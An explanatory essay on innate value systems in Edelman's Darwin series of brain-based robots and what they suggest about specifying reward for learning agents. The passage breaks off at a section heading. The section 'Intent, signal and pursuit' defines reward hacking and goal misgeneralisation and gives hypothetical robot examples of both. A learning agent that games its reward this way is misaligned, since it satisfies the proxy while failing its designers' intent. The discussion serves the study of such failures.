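# What innate value systems in brain-based robots reveal about specifying goals for learning agents

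## What is an innate value system?

An innate value system is a part of a real or simulated brain that responds to a few kinds of significant event before any learning. When it responds, it broadcasts a signal that controls how much the connections between neurons change. In an animal, such events include the taste of food and a sudden loud noise. The biologist Gerald Edelman gave the idea a central place in his theory of the brain, and from about 1990 his group built simulated nervous systems to test it, most of them controlling wheeled robots. The group built in a few crude signals of good and bad and left the robots to learn the rest from experience. People who train learning machines by scoring their behaviour face a similar design problem, since they too choose a small signal in advance and then have to accept what the machine learns from it.

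Edelman counted about six value systems in the human brain in an interview recorded in 2005 (*The idea of value*, Web of Stories). One is the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells that releases noradrenaline all over the brain. Others release dopamine or acetylcholine. Neuroscientists call this diffuse release neuromodulation, because it changes the way many neurons respond or learn at once. *Value-dependent selection in the brain* (Friston, Tononi and colleagues, 1994) explains why such systems are suited to signalling value: they respond to cues that mattered in evolution, their fibres reach areas across the brain, and the substances they release can alter how synapses (the connections between neurons) change in strength.

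### Selection among varied circuits

Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection, first published in 1978 and better known as neural Darwinism, starts from two puzzles. The first is that animals of the same species behave competently even though their brains differ in fine wiring far more than an engineer would tolerate in any machine. The second is that a newborn animal must make sense of a world that is not already divided into labeled objects. In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) argued that both puzzles undermine the comparison of brains with computers, because a computer needs exact wiring and signals with a fixed meaning.

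His alternative resembles the working of the immune system. A body produces an enormous variety of antibodies before it meets a particular germ, and then multiplies the cells whose antibodies happen to fit. Nothing instructs the antibody what shape to take. Edelman proposed that brains learn in a comparable way:

1. Development produces variety. Cells divide, migrate, die and send out fibres in ways that the genes do not fully fix, and the outcome is a large stock of slightly different circuits. Edelman's unit is the neuronal group, a collective of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons.
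2. Experience strengthens some of these circuits and weakens others, without much change to the anatomy. A circuit that took part in a successful response becomes more likely to respond the next time.
3. Two-way signalling between the brain's many maps, which Edelman called reentry, ties together the responses to one object, so that its shape, colour and movement belong to a single thing.

The second step needs a standard of success. In evolution that standard is reproduction, but synapses do not reproduce, and Edelman wrote instead of their "differential amplification". Something must determine which synapses are amplified, and in his theory that is value. He told Web of Stories that selection within one brain "can't occur unless you've already inherited something that we call value".

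The Los Angeles Times' *Prestigious Brain Research Group to Relocate in S.D* (1991) called the theory controversial, and Francis Crick had already attacked it in an article titled "Neural Edelmanism". Edelman replied that his critics misunderstood selection, and he made the fairly modest claim that his models showed the theory to be self-consistent. The value system can be judged separately from this dispute, because an engineer can build one into a machine and watch what the machine learns even if brains do not work by selection among neuronal groups.

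### Reaching for an object

The clearest example is Darwin III, a simulated creature that learned to reach with a four-jointed arm. It stayed in one place and had a movable eye. Many combinations of joint angles bring the hand of such an arm to the same spot, so the target's position does not determine which movement to make. This is known as Bernstein's problem, after the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein. A conventional engineer would write equations to choose a movement, but Olaf Sporns and Edelman, in *Solving Bernstein's Problem* (1993), used selection to find one.

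At first the arm moves in all directions. Occasionally a movement brings the hand towards the target, and value rises as the hand gets closer. The rise strengthens the synapses that were active just before it, which makes similar movements more likely. Movements that take the hand elsewhere are not reinforced in this way. The scheme does not specify which movements to make. Edelman's published traces show the hand leaving a standard starting point in many directions before training and heading for the target area afterwards.

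Darwin III's eye learned under an even simpler rule, which Edelman paraphrased as "seeing is better than not seeing". When light strongly stimulated the centre of the simulated retina, the value system strengthened whichever synapses had recently been active. The rule doesn't describe how to follow a moving light, but with experience the eye came to follow one. Copies of Darwin III with the value networks converged on similar behaviour, though no two behaved identically. When the experimenters removed the networks, behaviour no longer converged.

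Edelman correctly stressed that the strengthening depended on structures inside the automaton, not on a measure of error from an outside observer. But a signal that grows as the hand approaches an object already contains a good deal of information about the task. Sporns and Edelman decided that the arm should get better at reaching, without specifying how it should reach. In an animal, evolution made the equivalent decision. Edelman himself called the values in his automata arbitrary, meaning that a designer could have picked others.

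### Why not program the behaviour?

Jeffrey Krichmar, who worked on the later Darwin machines and is their main first-hand historian, recalls in *Neurorobotics* (2018) that when this work began, most "intelligent" robots ran on a model of the world, a reasoning engine and a set of rules. Edelman's group avoided rules because they wanted to learn how brains work, and a robot that follows a written program provides evidence mostly about the program. The Neurosciences Institute, which Edelman directed, held that nervous systems function only in interaction with a body and its surroundings, so a disembodied simulation would not be enough either. Experimenters can also record every neuron and synapse in a robot's simulated brain throughout learning, which is not possible in any animal experiment.

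Edelman called these machines brain-based devices. Seth, McKinstry and colleagues, in *Active sensing of visual and tactile stimuli by brain-based devices*, define them as physical devices whose behaviour is controlled by a simulated nervous system modelled on vertebrate anatomy and physiology. Such a device has a large neural simulation and a body, and can learn by exploring on its own. Krichmar (2021), in *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, adds that they all had a value system.

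Edelman (2007) wrote in *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* that brain-based devices categorise signals from the environment "without a priori instruction". This means only that nobody gives the device a list of categories or a set of labelled pictures. It has to form its own groupings from what it senses as it moves about, and two identical devices with different histories form different internal patterns for the same object. But designers still choose the device's sensors, anatomy, reflexes and value system. Darwin VII, for example, had a built-in "taste" for metal blocks that conduct electricity well, and used it to learn which visual patterns to approach.

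Researchers also hoped that learning would work better. Edelman's evidence was five football games in 2005, in which his group's robot, built on a Segway scooter, beat a Carnegie Mellon University Segway that used conventional artificial intelligence every time. He attributed this largely to his robot's ability to learn from experience beforehand, but five games between two machines that differed in many ways cannot establish that. Edelman's robot had programmed reflexes as well as a simulated brain. It also had a hoop of plastic tubing around its body, which Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, say trapped balls that would otherwise have bounced off before the slow sensors could react.

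### The Darwin series and its laboratories

The Neurosciences Institute began in New York in 1981, on the campus of The Rockefeller University, and moved to La Jolla, California, in 1993. Darwin III, published in 1990 while the institute was still in New York, was simulated entirely on a supercomputer, as were its surroundings. The simulated surroundings worried Edelman because a designer who makes both the brain and the world can build in a bias without noticing. Darwin IV, published in 1992, therefore had a real body. It was a wheeled machine about a metre high, with a camera for an eye and a magnetic snout that sensed electrical conductance.

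Three later machines matter most here. Darwin V (1998) could learn preferences and predict the value of objects. Darwin VII, which Krichmar and his colleagues first reported in 2000, gripped and "tasted" blocks. Darwin X (2005) had a detailed model of the hippocampus, a brain structure that animals need to remember places and events. Its task was to find a patch of floor that its camera could not see.

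It is a little unclear who first had the idea of a value system. Krichmar credits Karl Friston's theoretical work at the institute in New York, published in 1994, but Edelman's 1993 review traces the group's use of the word "values" to a 1990 chapter on Darwin III. Krichmar left La Jolla in 2008 for the University of California, Irvine, where he made value systems his main subject. A third centre was Rolf Pfeifer's artificial intelligence laboratory in Zurich, which put more weight on bodies than on brains. The gait of its four-legged robot "puppy" came chiefly from springy joints and the friction of its feet, and Krichmar remembers from a visit that the choice of materials was often the most important design decision. Krichmar and Hwu later combined the Irvine and Zurich traditions by grounding the design principles of Pfeifer and his co-author Josh Bongard in neuroscience and adding further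 principles from brain research.

### Reward, policy and the other meaning of "value"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that trains agents by scoring them. At each step the agent observes its situation, or state, and takes an action. A reward function, which is a rule that the designer writes or obtains in some other way, then assigns a number to what the agent has just done or reached. The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over time. Rewards that come later usually count for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the quantity to maximise is the expected size of

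r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In reinforcement learning, the value function V(s) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it keeps to its policy. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a platform, which ends the trial, and 0 for every other step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, if the agent will reach the platform on its third step from now, its current state has a value of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, although it has received no reward yet.

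Edelman instead uses "value" for an event in the nervous system that changes how synapses are altering at that moment. It is most similar to reward in reinforcement learning, because an innate value system that responds only to the platform would not respond three steps away, where V(s) is already 0.81. The two meanings of "value" become more similar when the value system itself can learn. Friston and colleagues showed in simulation that a neutral cue that regularly comes before an innately valued event can acquire value of its own, and a signal that responds to such a cue has begun to predict the event.

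A value system is only loosely comparable to reward. Reinforcement learning theorists start with a total reward to maximise and derive learning rules from it, whereas Edelman's group started with anatomy and a rule for changing synapses, and the machine's "objective" is whatever those produce. Value signals also do not always mean "good" or "bad". Curiosity, novelty and uncertainty can carry a value signal, as harm can (Krichmar and Röhrbein, 2013, *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots*). For example, a burst of noradrenaline after an unexpected noise can sharpen attention and promote learning without marking the noise as something to seek out.

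### Intent, signal and pursuit

With Darwin X, we can separate what designers want from what they build and what they get. The robot moved around an enclosure with strips of coloured paper on its black walls. A disc of reflective black paper, the "hidden platform", lay on the black floor. The robot's camera could not pick out the disc, but an infrared detector responded when the robot was directly over it, and that response triggered positive value.

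The designers wanted the robot to remember a place and navigate to it by landmarks, as a rat does in the equivalent test in a tank of cloudy water. The signal responded only to a reflection beneath the robot. This is a proxy, a measurable thing that stands in for what the designer wants but may not always match it. The trained robot had learned a third thing, to go to a particular location. Edelman reports that after 8 to 10 runs it went directly to the platform from any starting point. When the experimenters took the platform away, it concentrated its search on the area where the platform had been, even though it could no longer get a signal there.

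Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the reward as written without doing what the designer wanted. The design of Darwin X permits this failure. If someone had placed a scrap of the same reflective paper beside the starting point, a robot that learned to sit on the scrap would have received positive value without having to remember or navigate. Edelman does not report testing this.

Goal misgeneralisation is a mismatch between the reward signal and what the agent learns to pursue. The reward is correct throughout training, but the agent learns to pursue something that merely coincides with it during training, and keeps pursuing it competently when conditions change. If the experimenters left the platform in place but moved the coloured strips to different walls, a robot that had learned to head for a spot near the red strips would drive straight to the wrong corner. A robot that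 just wandered around would be a different case, because it would have lost its competence as well as its aim.

One practical way to tell the two failures apart is to look at how much reward the agent collects while it is going wrong. An agent that hacks its reward collects plenty, while one whose goal has misgeneralised usually fails to collect it. Both diagnoses also require knowing what the designer intended. For example, an experimenter studying memory hopes to see Darwin X search the empty floor, since trained rats do the same, but someone who wanted a machine for finding platforms would see that search as a fault.

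## How does a value signal shape what a robot learns?

Darwin VII is the best robot for answering this question because Edelman published its wiring and equations in enough detail to trace a signal from the gripper to the wheels. Its value signal controlled how fast connections changed after an important event. Reflexes that the designers had built in separately determined whether the robot learned to approach something or back away from it.

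### The robot and its blocks

Darwin VII had a wheeled base 16 inches (about 40 cm) across, a camera, two microphones and a gripper that could only open and close. According to Edelman, its simulated brain had about 20,000 neuronal units in 18 areas. Each unit represented the average activity of about 100 real neurons, from 0 (silent) to 1 (firing as fast as possible). The simulation ran on a cluster of up to 12 computers, which communicated with the robot by radio. About every 200 milliseconds, the cluster read the sensors, updated all the units and changeable connections, and sent new commands to the motors.

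The robot moved around an enclosure with black walls and a black floor, on which the experimenters had scattered metal blocks 6 cm wide. The top of each block had a white pattern of either several blobs or even stripes. Contacts in the robot's gripper measured how well the sides of a block conducted electricity, and this served as its sense of taste. The experimenters made the striped blocks conduct well, which tasted good, and the blob blocks conduct badly, which tasted bad. They could equally have reversed the pairing, as Edelman told Web of Stories about the earlier Darwin IV.

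The blocks also made sounds. A flashlight pointing the same way as the camera shone on light sensors in any nearby block, and the block played a tone of 3.9 kHz if it had stripes and 3.3 kHz if it had blobs. Each pattern therefore always came with the same tone and taste.

### What the designers fixed and what could change

Before any training, Darwin VII drove forward by default and backed away from walls, which it detected with eight infrared sensors around its body. When a block entered its gripper, the robot picked the block up and measured its conductivity. A separate circuit steered it towards anything that contrasted in brightness with the background. The designers had fixed the strengths of this circuit's connections based on an earlier learning study, so some of Darwin VII's innate behaviour came from earlier learning.

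The most important built-in connections started from the taste sensors. One set of sensors responded to strong conductivity and excited a small motor area that made the robot approach. The other set responded to weak conductivity and excited a second motor area that made the robot back away. The robot acted once one motor area's activity exceeded the other's by more than 0.3. At first, only a taste could produce a difference that large.

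Learning could not alter any of these links. It worked on other connections, which the table lists below the fixed ones.

| From | To | Can it change? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Wheels, through a tracking area | No | Steers the robot towards bright objects |
| Taste sensors | Approach and retreat areas | No | Good taste causes approach, bad taste causes retreat |
| Taste sensors | Value system | No | Either taste sets off a value signal |
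| Pattern detectors | Higher visual area | Yes | Groups what the camera sees into categories |
| Higher visual area and hearing area | Approach and retreat areas | Yes | Lets a pattern or tone set off a movement |
| Higher visual area and hearing area | Value system | Yes | Lets a pattern or tone set off a value signal |

The designers also supplied detectors for the features that distinguished the blocks, which were blobs, short horizontal lines and short vertical lines. A striped block could appear in either orientation, depending on how the gripper held it. The robot still had to combine the detectors' responses into categories and learn which category went with which taste. The units in its simulated ears were likewise tuned to a narrow range around the two tones, with preferred frequencies between 2.9 and 4.2 kHz.

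### The learning rule

In the simplest models of learning in the brain, the change in a connection depends on how active the sending and receiving units are. Darwin VII's rule adds a third factor, the value signal V, a single number broadcast to many connections at once. Neuroscientists call this a three-factor learning rule.

Let x be the activity of the sending unit, y the activity of the receiving unit, c the present strength of the connection and c₀ its strength before any learning. On each cycle the strength changes by

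Δc = V × [η · x · y · B(y) − ε · (c − c₀)]

Here η is a fixed learning rate and ε is a rate of forgetting, which pulls the connection back towards its starting strength. The equation printed in Edelman's supplement leaves out x, the sending unit's activity, which is almost certainly a misprint. His text lists that activity among the factors, and x appears in his corresponding rule for connections that don't depend on value. Without x, seeing a striped block would strengthen the connections from stripe units and blob units by the same amount, and the robot could never learn to treat the two patterns differently.

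The function B(y) determines whether a connection gets stronger or weaker. Edelman adapted it from a rule that Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro published in 1982, and it has three pieces:

- B(y) = −k₁y, when y is at most θ/2
- B(y) = k₁(y − θ), when y is between θ/2 and θ
- B(y) = (k₂/ρ) · tanh(ρ(y − θ)), when y is above θ

The constants k₁ and k₂ set the slopes, and ρ, which is always 6, makes the strengthening level off. The threshold θ matters most. Active inputs grow stronger when the receiving unit's activity is above θ and weaker when it is below. The threshold moves by 0.25(y² − θ) on each cycle, so a unit that keeps firing at 0.8 ends up with a threshold of 0.64. If its activity then drops to 0.5, its active inputs begin to weaken. That same activity would strengthen the active inputs of a unit that had been firing at 0.6, because its threshold would be only 0.36.

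V stands outside the brackets, so it multiplies the learning and the forgetting alike. If x and y stayed constant, the two would balance when

c = c₀ + (η/ε) · x · y · B(y)

and V does not appear in this result. It changes how quickly a connection reaches its final strength, without changing what that strength is. In a moving robot x and y vary all the time, and then V does affect the outcome, because moments with a high V count for more than moments with a low one.

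### The value signal over time

The value area had only four units. When they became active, V did not jump up at once. It followed this equation:

V(d) = 1 + f(d) × [S + (d − 1) · V(d − 1)] / d

S is the average activity of the four units, and d counts the cycles since they became active, from 1 to 9. The weight f(d) is 0.1 for the first two cycles, rises to 0.3 and then 0.7, stays at 1 for cycles 5 and 6, and then falls to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. In the printed formula, S and the carried-over value are both in the numerator over d, and f(d) multiplies the whole fraction. This grouping also fits the weights, because if f(d) multiplied only S, V would still be rising at cycle 9, when it would reach about 7.6, and the signal would have no peak.

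The table shows the equation's results for two cases. In the first, the value area stays fully active (S = 1) for all nine cycles. In the second, it is fully active for the first cycle and inactive after that.

| Cycle (d) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| V, area stays active | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 2.69 | 3.41 | 3.15 | 1.86 | 1.18 |
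| V, area active once | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 2.92 | 2.75 | 1.72 | 1.15 |

V peaks about 1.2 seconds after the value area becomes active. Edelman explains that the weights are there to delay the signal and spread it out. The delay helps because, by the time V is high, the taste has already excited one of the motor areas and the pattern on the block in the gripper is still in the camera's view. The units for the sight and the movement are then active together just when connections are changing fastest.

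V peaks at 3.4 if the value area keeps firing and at 2.9 if it fires once, so V depends mostly on whether the area fires and only slightly on how long. V never falls below 1, because nothing in the equation can be negative, so the connections keep changing at a basic rate even when nothing important is happening. A significant event speeds this up for a short time. If the other activity stayed constant, a connection would change about twice as much over the 1.8 seconds as it would with V at 1.

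### Good and bad came from the reflexes

Suppose an untrained robot meets its first blob block. The tracking circuit steers it towards the white patches, the block enters the gripper, and the gripper closes. The bad-taste sensors respond. Their fixed connections excite both the retreat area, which makes the robot back away, and the value area. The visual units that respond to blobs are also active, and as V rises, their connections to the retreat area grow stronger. The approach area is quiet, so the connections leading to it barely strengthen. After enough such encounters, the sight of blobs alone excites the retreat area strongly enough to make the robot back away without touching the block.

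With a striped block, the sequence is the same except that the good-taste sensors excite the approach area. The value area responds to both tastes, and V rises above 1 in both cases, so a recording of V alone would not show whether the robot had just tasted something good or bad.

Darwin VII's equations contain no negative value. A bad taste strengthens connections just as a good one does, and the connections it strengthens happen to lead to retreat. This fits Edelman's statement that the value system signals the "salience" of cues, which means how much they matter. It fits less well with *Design Principles and Constraints Underlying the Construction of Brain-Based Devices*, where Krichmar and Edelman (2008) write that positive value makes the behaviour that produced it more likely, and that negative value "biases synaptic change in the opposite direction". That describes the robot's behaviour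 fairly well, because it stops picking up blob blocks after a few bad tastes, but it doesn't match the equations. The same objection applies to *The robot that thinks like you*, a New Scientist report from the laboratory in which Fox (2005) describes a simulated squirt of dopamine whenever the robot tasted a good block. According to the published wiring, a bad block would have set off a value signal too.

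The reflexes may even have contributed more to the learning than the value signal did. At first, the retreat area became strongly active only when the gripper sensed a bad taste, so the rule would still have linked blobs to retreat if V had stayed at 1 throughout, though more slowly. Edelman tested Darwin III without its value networks, but his account of Darwin VII includes no such test, so it is hard to say how much Darwin VII's learning depended on them.

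A later robot from the same laboratory, built on a Segway, used a reflex to learn to drive along a path between orange traffic cones. At first it relied on the built-in reflex, which turned it away from any cone within 12 inches, and it drove clumsily and crookedly. The infrared reading that triggered the reflex also served as an error signal for a simulated cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Krichmar and Edelman describe how, with practice, the robot learned to predict from the moving camera image when the reflex was about to occur. It slowed down before bends, turned the right way in advance, and drove smoothly along the middle of the path without triggering the reflex. In both robots, an innate reaction supplied the correct response, and the robot learned to connect that response to an earlier cue.

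Edelman describes Darwin VII's learning as instrumental conditioning, in which an animal learns that an action has a consequence. The mechanism looks closer to the conditioning of Pavlov's dogs, in which a neutral cue comes to trigger a reflex that food already triggered. The learning rule requires only that the pattern, the reflex and the value signal occur close together, whether or not picking up a block caused the taste.

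### What the robots learned

Edelman's group trained seven "subjects". All seven used the same physical robot and the same general anatomy, but each started with its own randomly generated fine wiring and then had its own history in the enclosure. At the start they picked up good and bad blocks equally often. After 10 encounters with each kind of block, the seven together responded correctly more than 90% of the time, which meant gripping the striped blocks and backing away from the blobs. Fox watched a robot learn this within half an hour of being switched on. (Fox also credits it with the abilities of an 18-month-old baby, which is a lot to claim for a machine that sorts two kinds of block.)

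The Darwin VII robots behaved alike, but Krichmar and Edelman (2002) found in *Machine Psychology* that each had a highly individual pattern of synaptic changes. Krichmar told Fox that different robots could use entirely different sets of neurons to recognise the same object. This matters for reading a machine's preferences from its connections, because a researcher who had found the "avoid blobs" connections in one robot would have had to start again with the next.

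*Machine Psychology* also proposes a mechanism for second-order conditioning, in which a cue that has become meaningful through learning makes another cue meaningful. The mechanism relies on the connections from the seeing and hearing areas to the value area. Suppose a robot has learned that the 3.9 kHz tone comes before a good taste. The tone now excites both the approach area and the value area, as the taste did. If the experimenters then play the tone whenever the robot sees a new pattern, the pattern's visual units are active together with the approach area while V is high, so their connections to the approach area strengthen. The robot can come to approach the pattern although it has never tasted anything with that pattern on it.

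Krichmar and Edelman also studied a robot that learned about good and bad tastes at different rates. Because V does not distinguish the two, the difference has to come from elsewhere in the design. The simplest way to produce it would be to set the learning rate η separately for connections to the approach area and connections to the retreat area. With a higher rate for retreat, the robot would give up on a kind of block after very few bad tastes. The choice of learning rates affects what the robot ends up avoiding as much as the choice of tastes does.

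In another experiment the group switched the tastes after training, so that striped blocks became bad and blob blocks became good. Edelman mentions this reversal learning but gives no figures. The wiring suggests that the robots should learn the new taste of striped blocks much more easily than that of blob blocks. A trained robot keeps gripping striped blocks, so it soon finds out that they taste bad. But it backs away from blob blocks before tasting them, and if it did this every time, it would never find out that they had become good. Each retreat could even strengthen the aversion, because the sight of blobs now excites both the retreat area and the value area. The forgetting term would counter this by slowly pulling connections back to their starting strength. The robots' responses were also imperfect, so they would still have picked up a blob block now and then.

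### A goal in several parts

In reinforcement learning, a designer could train a robot on the same task with one reward function, such as +1 for gripping a block that conducts well and −1 for gripping one that conducts badly. The reward's sign distinguishes good from bad, its size determines how strongly the robot learns, and its timing determines what the robot learns from. If the designer reverses the signs, the same training produces a robot that prefers blocks that conduct badly.

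Darwin VII had no such number. Its apparent goal, to pick up good blocks and avoid bad ones, came from several built-in parts working together. The tracking circuit and gripper made sure the robot met blocks and tasted them. The taste sensors divided blocks into two kinds, and fixed connections to the motor areas made one kind attractive and the other repellent. The value system made the robot learn faster just after a taste. The experimenters used their own standard of a "correct" response to score the results, but the robot never received the score.

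Krichmar and Edelman contrast their approach with conventional controllers, which need an engineer to specify an error signal in advance. But in Darwin VII, the fixed connection from the good-taste sensors to the approach area determines much of what an error signal would.

Spreading the goal out in this way changes which mistakes a designer can make. If an engineer had swapped the two connections from the taste sensors to the motor areas, the robot should have learned to seek out blobs and avoid stripes. Checking the value signal would not have revealed the fault, because the value system would have been working as intended. An error in the sign of a reward function reverses the goal directly, but a value area that fired at the wrong moments could not have reversed it by itself. It would have sped up the learning of whatever the robot was doing at the time. These are predictions from the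 wiring, and Edelman reports no experiment on either fault. In Darwin X, his group moved the difference between good and bad into the value signal itself, so that finding the platform strengthened connections and hitting a wall weakened them.

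## What did the robots come to pursue?

After training, the robots were drawn to more than the few events their designers had wired in as good. A striped pattern, a patch of bare floor and a cluster of red objects each came to attract at least one robot. In some cases, the robot had learned that the thing came before an innately valued event. In others, the robot's own movements had changed what it was likely to meet next. It is harder to say whether the robots pursued any of these things as goals or had only formed habits that led to them.

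### How a neutral cue acquires value

The events that trigger an innate value system tend to come late. Darwin VII's value signal lasted less than two seconds after a taste, so it could speed up learning about the block in the gripper, but not about the turn that had brought the block into view ten seconds earlier. Friston and colleagues addressed this by letting the value signal also change the connections that lead into the value system. A neutral cue can then acquire value, and the animal or robot can learn from whatever led up to the cue. Value can spread back through a sequence of actions as this repeats.

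They tested the idea in a simulated nervous system, which first learned a simple eye movement that brought a visual stimulus to the centre of its retina. It learned better when the researchers allowed the connections into the value system to change. They then tried second-order conditioning, and the model learned to tell sounds apart even though no innately good event directly rewarded this. It still learned despite slight negative reinforcement.

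The model learned despite a penalty, so acquired value can outweigh innate value, at least when the innate signal is weak. Predicting what a machine will seek after training therefore requires knowing which cues came before the valued events, as well as its innate values. The model's sensory units also came to respond more strongly to the valuable cues, so acquired value affected both what the model sensed and what it did.

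### What Darwin V learned to avoid

In *Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior*, Sporns (2001) put a changeable value system into a real robot, Darwin V. At first, only the taste of an object triggered the robot's value signal. As it explored, it learned to recognize objects by sight alone, approaching those with stripes and avoiding those with blobs, much as Darwin VII later did. Meanwhile, the connections from its visual areas to its value system changed until the sight of an object alone could trigger a value signal.

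Sporns then disabled acquired value. The value signal no longer shifted from the taste to the sight that preceded it, and the robot's learned aversion faded quickly. In another experiment, a sound reliably came before an aversive object appeared. Darwin V learned to reject the object first by sight and later on hearing the sound alone.

It makes sense that the aversion suffered, because a robot that backs away from blobs cuts off the signal it learned from, as the wiring of Darwin VII also implied. Each good taste of a striped object, by contrast, renews what the robot has learned. Acquired value replaces the missing signal. The sight of blobs triggers a value signal along with the retreat, and this signal strengthens both the connections that cause the retreat and those that let the sight trigger the signal.

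From then on the aversion can maintain itself without any bad taste. How long it lasts depends on how fast the connections weaken between encounters. Suppose a tenth of the learned strength is lost between one encounter and the next. Without a value signal, less than half is left after seven encounters. If the value signal triggered by the sight restores half of each loss, the aversion takes about twice as long to fall that far. If it restores the whole loss, the aversion never fades. Sporns's result shows that the loop slowed forgetting in Darwin V, but the aversion might still have faded eventually.

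The designers wanted a robot that avoided bad-tasting objects, and they got one as long as the objects with blobs tasted bad. But the trained robot was responding to blobs, and later to a sound. With this loop, as with Darwin VII's wiring, the robot could also keep avoiding blobs after they began to taste good. Disabling acquired value doesn't test whether Darwin V would have failed in this way.

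### How Darwin X learned to value a place

Darwin X, the robot that searched for a hidden platform, had a more elaborate value system, in which a place acquired value. The enclosure measured 16 by 14 feet, and the platform, a disc two feet across, covered about 1.4% of the floor. Edelman reports on nine subjects, which again shared one physical robot. Each completed 16 trials from four starting positions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per trial.

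The median time to find the platform fell from 532.1 seconds in the first four trials to 223.5 seconds in the last four, a statistically significant 2.4-fold improvement (p < 0.01). (Fox reports a threefold improvement between the first and tenth attempts.) Darwin X still took nearly four minutes to cross a room after learning the way, partly because it regularly stopped to choose a direction. Each time, it faced three headings 60° apart for three seconds each, so every decision took at least nine seconds. The plotted paths are better evidence of learning, since they wander in the early trials and are more or less direct in the late ones.

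The simulated hippocampus tracked the robot's location. Its units came to respond much like cells in a rat's hippocampus, some of which fire only when the rat is in a particular place. The hippocampus connected to the value system and to a motor area that represented headings. The value system could modify only these connections, so any attraction the robot developed to a place had to be stored in them.

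The signal that modified them was a prediction error, meaning the difference between what happened and what the value system had led the robot to expect. Let S be the activity of the value system, R⁺ the signal from the platform detector and R⁻ the signal from hitting a wall. "Earlier" means one cycle of a slow rhythm in the simulated hippocampus, about 2.6 seconds before. The error, TD (for "temporal difference"), followed three rules:

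- On the platform: TD = R⁺ − S(earlier)
- On hitting a wall: TD = S(earlier) − R⁻
- At all other times: TD = S(now) − S(earlier)

A positive TD strengthened connections and a negative one weakened them. The table shows examples with invented values of S and with R⁺ and R⁻ both equal to 1.

| Event | S earlier | Signal now | TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the platform for the first time | 0 | R⁺ = 1 | +1.0 |
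| Reaching the platform after training | 0.8 | R⁺ = 1 | +0.2 |
| Approaching the platform after training | 0.3 | S = 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Moving away from it after training | 0.7 | S = 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Hitting a wall | 0.1 | R⁻ = 1 | −0.9 |

At first the platform does all the teaching. As the hippocampus learns to drive the value system, the platform becomes less of a surprise and teaches less, while the approach to it produces a positive signal of its own. S now behaves much like the value function of reinforcement learning, because it rises as reward gets nearer. (The rule for walls has an odd consequence as printed. The more strongly the robot expects a reward when it hits a wall, the less the collision weakens its connections.)

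The robot chose among its three headings at random, but was more likely to choose those that produced more activity in the heading area. Even small differences in activity had a large effect on the odds. If one heading produced an activity of 0.50 and the other two 0.45, the robot would choose the first 79% of the time. If the other two produced 0.40, it would choose the first 96% of the time. A modest amount of learning could therefore turn wandering into a fairly direct route.

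### Searching where the platform had been

After the experimenters removed the platform, Darwin X searched the spot where it had been. The robot's detector had nothing left to detect there, so the search shows that it was using what it had learned about the place. Edelman gives no figures for this search.

The equations suggest that Darwin X would have been slow to stop searching for a missing platform. None of the three rules detects that an expected platform is missing. When the robot reaches the empty spot, the hippocampus still drives the value system, S is still high, and TD is zero or slightly positive. TD turns negative only when the robot leaves and S falls. If learning continued during the test, it would have helped keep the robot searching there by strengthening the connections that favoured approaching the spot when the robot approached, and weakening those that favoured leaving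 when it left.

The attraction would still have weakened gradually, because forgetting in Darwin X, unlike in Darwin VII, continued at a steady rate regardless of what the value system was doing. But the robot had no quick way to learn that the platform was gone. As in Darwin V's loop, a learned predictor keeps producing the signal that supports the behaviour after the original event has stopped.

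### A robot that gathered its rewards into clusters

A value system can also register a missing reward. Animals predict the probable time and size of future rewards (Schultz, 1997). Certain dopamine cells in monkeys fire when the animal receives unexpected juice. After training, they fire at the cue that precedes the juice, and they briefly stop firing if the juice doesn't arrive on time. *Neuromodulation and plasticity in an autonomous robot* (Sporns and Alexander, 2002) describes a robot with a model of the dopamine and noradrenaline systems that produced similar signals, including precisely timed negative ones when a reward was late or absent. This robot could therefore correct its expectation at the moment a reward failed to appear, which the published rules for Darwin X didn't allow.

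Sporns and Alexander (2002), in *Dopamine, reward conditioning, and robot behavior*, also found that the robot's value system developed differently in different surroundings, and they trace the difference to the robot's interaction with its environment. Two robots with the same innate values could therefore acquire different values in different places. The robot's behaviour was part of that interaction, and in one experiment it changed the surroundings.

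In that experiment, touching a red object counted as a reward. At first the red objects were spread fairly evenly across the floor, and the robot saw, approached and grabbed them at fairly regular intervals. As it handled them, it gradually moved them into clusters. Rewards then came in rapid bursts, each after a delay while the robot reached a cluster. The clusters kept the robot on restricted paths, where it met one reward after another. The new timing also changed the connections the robot used to predict rewards.

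Neither the experimenters nor the robot planned the clusters. The experimenters did not move the objects, and the robot's learning rates and other internal settings stayed the same throughout, but the robot's own actions changed its environment. The experimenters suggested that a similar process might contribute to addiction in humans, but left that for later work.

The value signal responded to the touch of a red object and to cues that predicted it. Clusters resulted from the way the robot moved, and they then made its existing attraction to red objects much more rewarding. Describing the robot as hoarding red objects would therefore go beyond the evidence. To test whether it pursued clusters as such, researchers could scatter the objects again and let it choose between gathering them and grabbing the nearest one. A robot that was only approaching red objects would take the nearest one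 every time and rebuild the clusters only as a by-product.

The experiment also suggests that designers may not be able to work out what a value signal will teach by looking at the environment where they place the machine. With Darwin VII, the experimenters decided which patterns went with which tastes, and the robot couldn't change the pairing. In this experiment, the spacing of rewards depended partly on what the robot did, as the training data of some modern agents depends on their actions. The objects were evenly spaced at the start, so their layout would not have predicted where the robot later spent its time.

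### When behaviour narrows what a robot senses

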